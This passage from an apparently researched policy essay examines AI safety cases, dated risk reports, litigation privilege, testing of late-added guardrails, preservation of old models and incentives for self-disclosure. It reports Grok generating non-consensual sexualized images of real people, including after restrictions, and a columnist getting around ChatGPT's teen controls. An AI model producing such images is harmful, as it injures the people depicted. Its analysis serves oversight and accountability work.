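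A chatbot also keeps changing after release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusable templates for "dynamic" safety cases, which developers would revise as evidence comes in. According to the paper, this is hard to do at scale because live systems produce too much data and there are no agreed standards for updating the safety argument automatically. A developer that releases an update every two weeks could reasonably decide in advance which kinds of change require a new review, and only log the rest.

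The EU has come closest to requiring such a record. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, whose text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that signs this part of the code must send the Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" for each model. The report has most of the parts of a safety case:

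| Part of a safety case | What the code requires in a Model Report |
|---|---|
| Claim and argument | A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable |
| Evidence | Test results, with random samples of the model's answers |
| Assumptions | How the developer expects people to use the model, and how uncertain it is about this |
| Known doubts | The limits of each safeguard, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |

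The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a serious incident, a near miss or something else has materially undermined the justification. Every update needs a date, a version number and a note of what changed and why. The AI Office normally gets the update within five business days, while the public sees a summary at most. The developer must also keep its records of tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release.

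CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that this part of the code goes far beyond current industry practice. But it covers only "systemic" risks. Every signatory has to assess four of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The code mentions public mental health as something to consider when looking for other systemic risks, so a developer might include conversations about suicide or might leave them out.

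### What developers publish

Most leading developers publish something less than a safety case. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A framework describes the tests and safeguards a company intends to use as its models improve, but contains no argument that a particular model is safe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish test results when they release a model. They and Anthropic ranked in the top three of the eight companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

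Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest public equivalent. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers the situation on a stated date and must discuss how safeguards have changed or departed from the previous report. The reports deal with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, so they would not help a family whose child had discussed suicide with a chatbot.

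A dated series of risk assessments lets an outsider compare the dates of a developer's risk ratings with the release of each model. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a model acting against its developer's intentions as very low. Its report on a later model, Mythos Preview, put the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August the company raised its rating to low.

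The August report also corrected the one from February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic had discovered that its filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic reviewed the conversations and found no clear misuse, but it raised its February risk assessment from very low to low. It explained that the February report had not considered these platforms.

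A dated series can also show that a company has changed its standard. Anthropic's threshold for the most dangerous biological capabilities used to cover models that could "significantly help" certain attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, which is a higher threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but without the earlier version nobody could tell whether a model had stayed below the threshold because it was safe or because the company had raised the threshold.

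### A fix, step by step

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Suppose another developer's chatbot has the same weakness, and the developer keeps a safety case. In Version 1, dated January 10, the developer claims that the chatbot responds safely in at least 99% of conversations in which a user shows signs of suicidal thinking. Its evidence is 2,000 test conversations of up to 20 messages, 10 of which (0.5%) contained unsafe responses. The developer assumes that conversation length makes no difference, and lists among the known doubts that nobody has tested this.

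1. On March 4, a mother reports that after 180 messages the chatbot stopped encouraging her son to seek help. The developer marks the assumption about length as contradicted.
2. On March 6, engineers finish testing longer conversations. The failure rate stays at 0.5% up to 100 messages, but of 400 conversations longer than that, 48 go wrong, or 12%. Version 2 narrows the claim to the first 100 messages.
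3. On March 7, the developer makes the product match the narrower claim. At 100 messages, the chatbot now stops discussing self-harm and connects the user to a crisis line. Some users may feel abandoned, so the developer adds that to the known doubts.
4. On March 25, engineers add a guardrail, a separate filter that checks the latest messages without reading the whole conversation, so its length should matter much less.
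5. By April 8, testers have run 1,000 new long conversations that the filter's designers have never seen. Four go wrong. (How to test such a filter properly is a large subject in itself.)
6. On April 10, a manager from outside the product team approves version 3. The claim now extends to 300 messages, the most that anyone has tested, and the interim limit moves to 300 as well. The new version assumes that the filter will work equally well with the next model, and it requires a new review when that model arrives.

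The list of assumptions matters in this example because the problem would not have been visible from the overall success rate. If 3% of these conversations run past 100 messages, the overall failure rate is 0.97 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 12%, or about 0.85%. The original claim of 99% was still true on average, even though the failure rate was 24 times as high in those long conversations as in the rest.

The EU code would handle most of these steps similarly if the developer treated self-harm as a systemic risk. The developer would have to update the Model Report after the incident, within a "reasonable" time. When a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This shouldn't delay an emergency filter, because the filter strengthens the justification. It could delay a retrained model, and probably should, since retraining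 can alter behavior unrelated to the incident.

### What the dates add to a dispute

If the mother sued and asked the jury to punish the company, the March and April fixes would look very different depending on what the January version contained.

| What the January version shows | What kind of risk it was | How the later fix looks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of long conversations failed 12% of the time, and executives approved the release | Known and accepted | Two months late, and made only after a complaint |
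| No mention of long conversations, though the company's own data showed that users had them | One that the developer should have found | Quick after the complaint, but an ordinary test would have made it possible before release |
| Tests passed at up to 300 messages, but a February update created the weakness | Newly discovered | Prompt |

Accepting a known risk is not automatically wrongful. The developer also accepted a failure rate of 0.5% in short conversations, and no chatbot will ever reach zero. A safety case can help the company because it records the reasons for accepting a risk at the time. If the company can explain its reasons only after it is sued, a jury may suspect that its lawyers came up with them.

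The second kind of risk is the hardest to judge. A missing entry proves that the developer didn't write the danger down, but the mother would still need to show that a reasonable developer would have looked for it. Hindsight bias makes the danger seem easier to foresee than it was. Safety cases that other developers wrote at the time could help by showing whether anyone else was testing long conversations in January.

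The version in the worked example falls between the first two rows, because the developer knew it had not tested long conversations but didn't know they were dangerous. A jury would probably want to know what the developer did next. Scheduling the tests for February would look responsible, but leaving the doubt on the list for a year would look much like accepting the risk.

The gap in Anthropic's filters seems to belong in the second row, because the company had switched them off and could have found the gap by checking. But the record shows that Anthropic did not know of the danger when it published its February rating, which would matter a great deal if anyone accused it of deception.

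Safety cases can show what a developer knew at the time only if their dates are genuine. A developer that expects a lawsuit could quietly edit an old version, or write a flattering one afterwards. Sending each version to a regulator, as the EU code requires, makes this much harder. Developers could also follow the example of METR, which published the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the differences.

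### Claimants can demand the record

In an American lawsuit, each side can normally demand the other's relevant documents, so the mother could obtain every version. Rule 407 would restrict only the parts of versions 2 and 3 that record the fix. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

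This gives developers a reason to be less candid. After finding the gap in its filters, Anthropic wrote that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A good safety case should include that kind of admission, but if a similar gap hurts someone, the claimant's lawyer will read it to the jury. The same report disclosed that people at the company had argued about whether to raise the risk rating, and a lawyer would ask for their messages too.

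American companies have tried to protect such documents with a "self-critical analysis" privilege. A privilege is a right to withhold evidence even when it is relevant. A federal court first recognized this one in 1970, for meetings at which hospital staff discussed how to improve care. Courts that accept it usually set four conditions, which Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* lists:

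1. The company was critically analyzing itself.
2. The public has a strong interest in keeping this kind of information flowing.
3. Companies would produce less of it if opponents could demand it.
4. The company expected to keep the document confidential, and did.

A published safety case fails the fourth condition, and an unpublished one might fail the third.

The leading case on whether safety reviews are privileged is the Ninth Circuit's *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, slipped on deck and badly injured his back. He blamed oil leaking from mooring equipment and asked for the previous year's minutes of the ship's safety committee. The trial judge ruled that most of them were privileged, and the jury found that the company had not been negligent. The appeals court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that companies have many reasons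 to review safety, including their reputation and the wish to avoid lawsuits, so they would rarely stop because someone might read the minutes. It added that carmakers had kept testing even after an internal Ford memo on the cost of a repair led to enormous punitive damages.

That addresses the fear that companies will stop holding safety reviews, but it gives little evidence about whether they will write down their doubts. Members of a safety committee can meet every month and still keep the worst of what they know out of the minutes.

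The court treated investigations after an accident differently, and seemed sympathetic to protecting the opinions and recommendations in them. But in 2000 it noted that it had never recognized the privilege. Gish explains in *The self-critical analysis privilege and environmental audit reports* that several federal courts elsewhere have accepted a qualified version. American Airlines once used the privilege successfully to withhold consultants' reviews from former employees. Lindsay and Solbakken write in *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege* that the privilege has led a "badgered existence" in their part of the country.

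California's state courts, where the Raines are suing, don't recognize the self-critical analysis privilege. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), an employee wanted the analyses of hiring practices that federal rules had required her employer to write. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the appeals court held that only the legislature can create a privilege. *Dowling* had suggested that it might be unfair to make a company hand over damaging assessments that the government had required. That argument would help a developer asked for its EU Model Reports, but after *Cloud* it is unlikely to succeed in California.

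### Protection through lawyers

A company has a better chance of keeping a review secret if it puts lawyers in charge. In *Greer v. County of San Diego* (Ninth Circuit, 2025), a sheriff's department had used a special board to review deaths in its jail. The board included the department's chief legal adviser, and its stated purpose was to consult lawyers about incidents that might lead to litigation. Two of the three judges held that attorney-client privilege protected the board's reports, because advice on avoiding future liability is legal advice. Judge Lucy Koh dissented in part, noting that some reports did not record a lawyer attending or speaking.

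The result is perverse for safety, because a board that cared more about preventing deaths and less about liability would have had a weaker claim to secrecy. California's state auditor had criticized this board for concentrating on legal risk. The board did not review natural deaths, about half of all deaths in custody, partly because they were unlikely to lead to a successful lawsuit. Only six of the 18 cases the auditor examined led to substantive changes.

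An AI developer might have its lawyers run incident reviews to keep them privileged, but this would give it only limited protection. Privilege covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a claimant could still get the test results. Engineers also need to read a safety case to use it, and the more widely a company shares a document for ordinary business, the harder it is to call it legal advice. If the candid analysis stays with the lawyers while the engineers work from a blander version, the company has recreated paper safety.

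### Whether the law should protect safety cases

In *The self-critical analysis privilege in the product liability context*, Hodges proposes a compromise in which courts would treat a company's self-critical analysis like a subsequent remedial measure. Claimants could still obtain it, but it would have some protection. If the protection worked as Rule 407 does, claimants couldn't use the analysis to prove fault but could use it to find witnesses and other documents.

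Congress has already done something similar in other fields. Since 2005 it has protected the analyses that hospitals send to official patient safety organizations, but not patients' medical records. It also bars the NTSB's own accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though courts can generally admit its investigators' factual findings.

The serious objection to protection is that it would hide what the company knew. *Dowling* warned that if product safety reviews were privileged, claimants would face a "nearly insurmountable barrier" to proving the malice that punitive damages require. They would also struggle to show that a manufacturer had concealed a danger, as people suing cigarette companies were then trying to do. Government lawyers would probably do better, since courts have refused to apply the privilege against federal agencies. But a family suing alone might never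 learn that executives had seen the 12% failure rate.

This objection seems decisive for anything written before the harm. The January version is the best available evidence of whether the developer accepted a known risk, so protecting it would remove the main benefit of dated versions. Hodges is concerned with companies that examine themselves while facing a lawsuit over an earlier event, and the case for protection is stronger there. A reasonable rule would protect the opinions in versions 2 and 3 when the mother sues, but leave the test results and dates available to her. It couldn't also protect those versions from a user hurt in June, because they would show what the developer already knew before that injury.

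Without protection, a developer may leave its doubts out of the January version. It would owe the same compensation if someone were hurt, but the injured person would find it harder to prove the knowledge that supports punitive damages. A requirement like the EU code's to list the conditions under which the safety argument would fail reduces this advantage, because leaving out a danger the developer knew about could itself be a violation.

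## Testing whether a guardrail added late works

The developer in that example tested its filter on 1,000 conversations that the filter's designers had never seen. Companies often announce a fix without publishing a test like that, so a court or regulator has little more than the announcement, which is weak evidence that the product has become safer. A filter may block the request that someone complained about but miss the same request when it is worded differently. A setting such as Tesla's one-pull option doesn't protect people who leave it off, and a company can reverse it later.

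Retraining changes the model itself, but it can have side effects. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) report on a July 2022 workshop of AI and security experts. They warn that fixing a flaw in a model may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at ordinary requests, and may not carry over to other versions. They therefore expected some developers to keep systems with known flaws online and only reduce the risk. The workshop was about deliberate attacks on an earlier generation of models, but the same trade-off arises when a chatbot trained to avoid discussing suicide refuses to help a worried parent.

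### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot built into the social media platform X. Its developer, xAI, now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. In December 2025, the company gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users were soon asking Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs.

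Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analyzed the images that Grok's account posted on X over 24 hours. Fortune (2026) reported that Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the five other leading websites for such images averaged 79.

The fixes came in stages. On January 3, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account saying that fixes for "lapses in safeguards" were urgently under way, though a chatbot's post is not necessarily a statement by the company. The company then stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. Virginia says this "simply made that generation profitable".

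In mid-January X announced broader restrictions. According to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*, the restrictions covered edits that put real people in revealing clothing, limited image generation to paying subscribers, and blocked some functions in places where the content is illegal.

According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, but not full nudity or explicit sex acts.

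| Reuters test | Prompts | Sexualized images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person in the picture was particularly vulnerable. They also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined. That comparison would be useful to a court considering whether a safer design was feasible.

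The restrictions reduced the number of images that Grok's public account produced, but judging them by that account alone would have overstated their effect. Virginia likewise alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website.

It is less clear whether Grok improved between the two Reuters tests. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. Reuters could not tell whether the difference came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance, and the companies did not answer its questions about what they had changed. Grok explained that the request was inappropriate in only seven of the 24 cases where it did not produce the image. Some of the other replies were blank or generic error messages, which may have come from a technical fault rather than a safeguard.

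### How regulators responded to the restrictions

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, had opened an investigation into X on January 12. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called the new restrictions "a welcome development" but kept investigating. Ofcom said it could not examine illegal images made with the standalone Grok service because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. It therefore had little power to investigate the part of the product that X's restrictions may have missed.

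Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on October 14, shows how a later fix can narrow a case. Ofcom had found that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography that X should have kept behind an age check. The problem arose only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X corrected it immediately, and Ofcom stopped assessing whether the company had met its duties to children. It made no findings on this, though it may return to it. This is a reasonable way to save staff time for the more serious allegations, but it leaves open whether X broke the law before the fix. Ofcom also did not say how it had checked that the new age gates worked.

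The rest of the investigation, on illegal content, was still open in October, and Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

Ofcom has less power over a fix that a company might reverse. In *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom explained that it can ask a court to block a service only while the breach continues. A site can therefore avoid a block by shutting out British users, then let them back in later. Ofcom suggested that Parliament allow orders against services that have stopped breaching the rules but could easily resume, which would address the same problem as the American rule on voluntary cessation.

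The European Commission said in January that it would "carefully assess" X's changes, and on January 26 it announced an investigation. It had not reached a decision by December 3, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission therefore cannot use X's reports to compare Grok before and after the restrictions.

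California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16. The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that Bonta welcomed the company's recent steps but still ordered it to stop creating and distributing the deepfakes. In February his office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had ended, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under investigation since January 16 in its entry *California Attorney General investigation into xAI*.

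Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026. Virginia calls X's January statements about its restrictions "false, deceptive or misleading" and seeks $2,500 for each willful violation and a court order. The company says it acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Rankin notes that both complaints draw heavily on investigative journalism. Outsiders can't now test Grok as it was in January, so tests that reporters ran at the time may become some of the best evidence of how well the restrictions worked.

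### Tests of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

Outsiders have also tested the controls that OpenAI introduced after the Raines sued. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, set up a parent's account and a teenager's account in the autumn of 2025. He got around the controls in about five minutes, and an alert about a conversation on suicide took about 24 hours to reach the parent's account. One person's test can't show how often the alerts fail or arrive late, but it does show that a working alert may come too late to help, which a list of new features would not reveal.

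The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested a different kind of change, from GPT-4o to its successor, GPT-5. For *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025), it gave both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 43% of GPT-4o's answers harmful, compared with 53% of GPT-5's. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Because both models received the same prompts, comparing their answers prompt by prompt could be more conclusive.

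OpenAI objected that the group had accessed the models through the company's developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that the study predated improvements made in October. Both objections are fair. The study is evidence about the models, but it doesn't show whether parental controls or other protections in the app would have stopped the harmful answers.

Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, and a laboratory at Stanford's medical school tested ChatGPT and three other chatbots that autumn, using teenagers' accounts where they could. The chatbots often handled a short, explicit message about suicide well but missed warning signs spread over a longer conversation. A test of only single messages would not have revealed this weakness, which OpenAI had acknowledged on the day of the Raine suit.

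All these tests came before the August 2026 release of ChatGPT for Teens. They provide some evidence about the 2025 protections and a reason to test the new ones in the same ways.

### How often a fix follows a harm

Most reported AI incidents don't seem to lead to a fix. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents from the public AIAAIC database. They developed response categories from 200 incidents that had led to substantial action. They then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, read the summary and linked articles for every incident and mark which responses had occurred.

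| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% |
| Fine, criminal charge or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 10.6% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| Permanent end of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% |

One incident can appear in several rows. The shares are rough, because GPT-4 Turbo's labels for responses matched the human labels only 87% of the time in a check of 200 incidents, and a 13% error rate is larger than most of the shares. The database also relies mainly on public sources such as news reports, so it will miss many fixes that companies made quietly. The gap between statements and design changes is still too large for this to explain easily.

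Xiao and colleagues warn that removing harmful content leaves the underlying flaw in place, so similar harms "may recur in new contexts". They add that companies sometimes bring back a discontinued feature in another form. Both warnings are plausible, but the researchers did not follow the incidents to count how many harms came back. A design change's inclusion in the table also doesn't mean that anyone outside the company checked whether it worked.

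### What a credible test needs

A test of a late guardrail has to separate the effect of the fix from everything else that might have changed. It needs at least five things:

- The old version and the new one. A low failure rate after the fix means little if the rate was just as low before it.
- The same inputs for both, under the same conditions. These include the type of account, the length of the conversation and any filters that surround the model.
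- Fresh inputs that the developer has not seen. Otherwise the developer may have fixed only the examples in the complaint.
- A count of wrongful refusals. A chatbot that refuses every question would pass any test that counted only harmful replies.
- Repetition after any later update that could weaken the guardrail.

The people who grade the replies shouldn't know which version produced them, especially if they work for the developer or the claimant. Testers also need to decide beforehand how to count blank replies and error messages.

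Once the developer has seen new test inputs, its engineers can train the next model on them, and a good score is then much weaker evidence that the guardrail works. An independent tester can keep most of the inputs secret and report only the results, with a few examples. The developer will reasonably complain that it can't repair failures it isn't allowed to see. One compromise is for the tester to hand over the failed inputs after each round and write new ones for the next.

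### An example with numbers

Suppose a chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm when users talk about it. The developer takes 50 prompts from users' complaints and runs each one 40 times on both the old and new versions, because chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time. This gives 2,000 replies from each version. Harmful replies fall from 8% to 1%, and the developer announces that it has cut them by almost 90%.

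An outside tester then writes 2,000 new prompts about the same danger, along with 2,000 harmless ones, such as questions from a student writing an essay on suicide prevention. The tester runs each prompt once on each version.

| What the test measures | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to the reported prompts | 8% | 1% |
| Harmful replies to new prompts | 8% | 5% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 2% | 4% |

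On new prompts, the fix removed three eighths of the harmful replies. That is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than a reader of the announcement would expect.

Suppose the chatbot has a million conversations a month in which this danger arises, and a tenth of them closely resemble the reported prompts. The old version would give 80,000 harmful replies. The new one would give 46,000, with 1,000 in the conversations that resemble those prompts and 45,000 in the rest. Anyone who applied the announced 1% to every conversation would expect only 10,000.

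The fix also causes refusals in harmless conversations. If harmless conversations on the subject are 20 times as common, it adds 400,000 refusals a month, or about 12 for each harmful reply prevented. Many people would accept that when the danger is suicide, but they might accept it less readily if many of the refused users were looking for help.

A small test could easily miss the improvement. With 100 new prompts, the tester would expect about eight harmful replies from the old version and five from the new one. Even if the guardrail had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about four times in ten. With roughly 1,000 new prompts for each version, the tester would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

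The old version's result on the new prompts is easy to overlook. If it had failed on 5% of them instead of 8%, the fix would have made no improvement beyond the reported prompts. The tester can't measure that rate if the developer has deleted the old version.

### Why the old version must survive the fix

A fix can erase the best evidence of what the injured person used. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote to one user on one day, but not how often it would have written something similar or whether a filter the company already owned would have blocked it. Lawyers need to know both to argue about defect and causation. The old version may also help the developer, for example by showing that the failure was extremely rare.

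Preserving the version means keeping the trained model along with the standing instructions, filters, settings and stored information about the user, which may also affect the chatbot's behavior. If any of these is missing, the other side can argue that the reconstructed chatbot isn't the one that caused the harm.

Time is short because updates are frequent. In the earlier example of a chatbot updated every two weeks, Ana was injured on March 10 and complained on May 20. By then, the developer had released five updates.

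American law requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party loses electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information can't be replaced, a federal judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The heaviest sanctions, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavorable, require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of it.

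California generally protects companies that lose data through the routine, good-faith operation of their systems. But in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a state appeals court held that this protection ends once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable or likely. A developer that overwrote the March version in April, before it heard of Ana, would probably face no sanction. After her complaint in May, it should at least stop deleting any copies it still has.

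Article 73 of the EU's AI Act addresses this problem more directly. After a serious incident with a high-risk system, the provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. The rule will apply along with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, but most general chatbots are not classed as high-risk. The code of practice for general-purpose models requires test records, which would help a tester, but nobody can use them to test new questions.

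The developer can preserve the old version of a dangerous chatbot without leaving it online, by copying it, restricting access to the copy and releasing the fix the same day.

### Cost, privacy and retired models

A large model that takes up two terabytes costs roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices, and many updates change only the instructions or filters, which take up very little space. Running an old model years later is harder, because it may need specialized chips and software that the company no longer maintains. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. That suggests cost is not a good excuse for a large developer to delete a model, though a promise to keep weights doesn't cover every filter and instruction used with them.

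A developer can retire a model without deleting it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while many suits over that model were pending. Outsiders can no longer test it there the way an ordinary user would have used it, but a court could still order access to a preserved copy. An app maker that builds on another company's model can save its own instructions and filters, but it has to ask the model's developer to keep the rest, and should probably do so as soon as it learns of an injury.

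Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping everything. In May 2025 a federal judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI protested that this broke its promises to users. Its duty to save new conversations ended that September. Preserving a model is less of a privacy problem because the company can store it without storing everyone's chats, though models sometimes memorize personal data from their training. Reconstructing what happened to one injured person requires their conversations and stored memories, which they or their family can usually agree to hand over.

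Access to an old version needs limits too. A model that readily produces sexual images of real people is dangerous no matter who has it, so a court might let an expert test it only on the developer's own machines, with a record of every request. Even then, testing whether an image generator still produces sexual images of children could be a crime in many countries. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorized testers make such checks. Without such permission, outsiders have to test milder requests, as Reuters did, and infer how the model would respond to the ones they can't legally test.

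## Whether credit for fixes encourages early disclosure of flaws

A developer usually learns of a flaw before outside testers do, from its own logs and tests. It can fix the flaw quietly, or fix it and tell a regulator before anyone else finds out, which lawyers call self-disclosure. Enforcement agencies often reduce the penalty for companies that come forward. That may not be enough to persuade an AI developer, because disclosure can also lead to private lawsuits, which may be the larger expense and which a regulator can't waive.

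### How large the discount has to be

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Kaplow and Shavell worked out how much a regulator should fine people who report their own violations. In their basic model, the regulator inspects people at random and fines the violators it catches. A violator who reports pays a smaller fine for certain and avoids inspection. A violator who cares only about the average fine will report if the smaller fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. With a full fine of $10 million and a 30% chance of being caught, the smaller fine can be at most $3 million.

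If the penalty for self-reporting is exactly $3 million, breaking the law costs as much as it did before, because a violator expects to lose $3 million either way. But the regulator saves money because it doesn't have to inspect companies that have already reported. If 200 of 1,000 companies break a rule and all 200 report it, a regulator that inspects 30% of the rest makes 240 inspections instead of 300. In this model, a deeper discount would make violations cheaper without bringing in more reports, since every violator already has enough reason to report.

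Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added cleanup to the analysis of self-reporting. A polluter that reports always cleans up as much as is worthwhile, while one that keeps quiet cleans up only if it is caught. Innes also found that the government can threaten companies that don't report with stiffer penalties at no cost, presumably because violators report and nobody ends up paying those penalties.

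This argument is weaker for software, because a developer can repair a chatbot without telling anyone. The fix protects future users, but people already hurt may never learn why, and other developers don't learn to look for the same flaw.

The chance of being caught also varies from flaw to flaw. If the regulator charges $3 million to those who report, a developer that thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught will stay silent, because silence costs it only $1 million on average. With this discount, developers would mostly report flaws that were likely to come out anyway, and the regulator would miss the well-hidden ones it most needs to hear about.

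### Adding private lawsuits

Kaplow and Shavell's basic model has one penalty, and the regulator controls it. A developer whose product has hurt people may also have to compensate them, and its report to the regulator may help them win. Suppose the fix costs the same whether or not the developer discloses the flaw. Disclosure is then cheaper if

(1 − r)F + aL < pF + bL

where

- F is the fine, and r is the share of it that the regulator waives for disclosure
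- L is the compensation the developer would owe to injured people
- p is the chance that the regulator catches a developer that stays silent
- a is the chance of having to pay L after disclosing, and b is the chance of having to pay it after staying silent.

In an invented example, F is $10 million, L is $40 million, p = 0.3, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. Silence costs 0.3 × $10 million + 0.2 × $40 million = $11 million. Disclosure costs 0.5 × $40 million = $20 million, even if the regulator waives the whole fine.

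| Rule | Cost of silence | Cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine either way | 11 | 30 |
| No fine after disclosure | 11 | 20 |
| No fine after disclosure, and half the fine for a fix made after being caught | 9.5 | 20 |
| No fine after disclosure, and an extra 30 for concealment if caught | 20 | 20 |

Credit for a fix made after detection discourages early disclosure, because it lowers the expected penalty for staying silent. Cure periods and some mitigating factors give this kind of credit. A regulator that wants to offer it and still get early reports has to punish concealment more heavily. With the fine halved, the extra penalty for concealment would have to be 35 instead of 30.

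An extra penalty of 30 is three times the original fine, and it only makes disclosure and silence equally costly. More inspections alone wouldn't be enough, since silence would cost only 18 even if the regulator caught every developer that hid a flaw. A jury could help by awarding punitive damages against these developers. If those damages were the only extra penalty, they would have to be 45, because a silent developer loses in court only 20% of the time.

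Lowering the compensation would also make disclosure cheaper. With the fine waived, disclosure costs less than silence once L falls below 10. But a developer that owed so little would have less reason to prevent the harm. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, describe many obstacles to holding developers liable in the United States for what their models write. They argue against broad immunity for developers but also caution against broad liability, and would prefer rules that encourage investment in particular safety techniques. Uncertain liability makes it harder to predict whether a developer will disclose, because two developers with the same flaw could reasonably make very different guesses about a, b and L.

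### Rules that tie credit to timing

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an audit policy since 1995, and the current version dates from 2000. A company that finds its own violation can avoid the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. The main conditions are:

- It found the violation through an audit or a similar system, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
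- It found and disclosed the violation before the government or a private claimant would probably have identified it.
- It told the EPA within 21 days of discovery.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days of discovery, and took steps to prevent another.
- The violation is not a repeat and did not cause serious actual harm.

A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75% reduction. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law, so delay can cost the company money, whereas under a cure period it may cost nothing.

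The 21 days begin when anyone at the company has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. This would matter at an AI company, where an engineer may notice something strange in a log weeks before a manager calls it an incident.

The federal Sentencing Guidelines for organizations, which apply to crimes, show unusually clearly how much timing can affect a fine. A judge starts with a base fine and a culpability score of 5, adjusts the score, and multiplies the base fine by a range that depends on the adjusted score. This table shows the effect of timing on a base fine of $10 million if nothing else changes the score.

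| What the company does | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Accepts responsibility | 4 | $8 million to $16 million |
| Also cooperates fully | 3 | $6 million to $12 million |
| Also reports the crime promptly, before an investigation is imminent | 0 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

Early reporting is worth far more here than cooperation that begins later. The score gives no separate points for fixing the problem.

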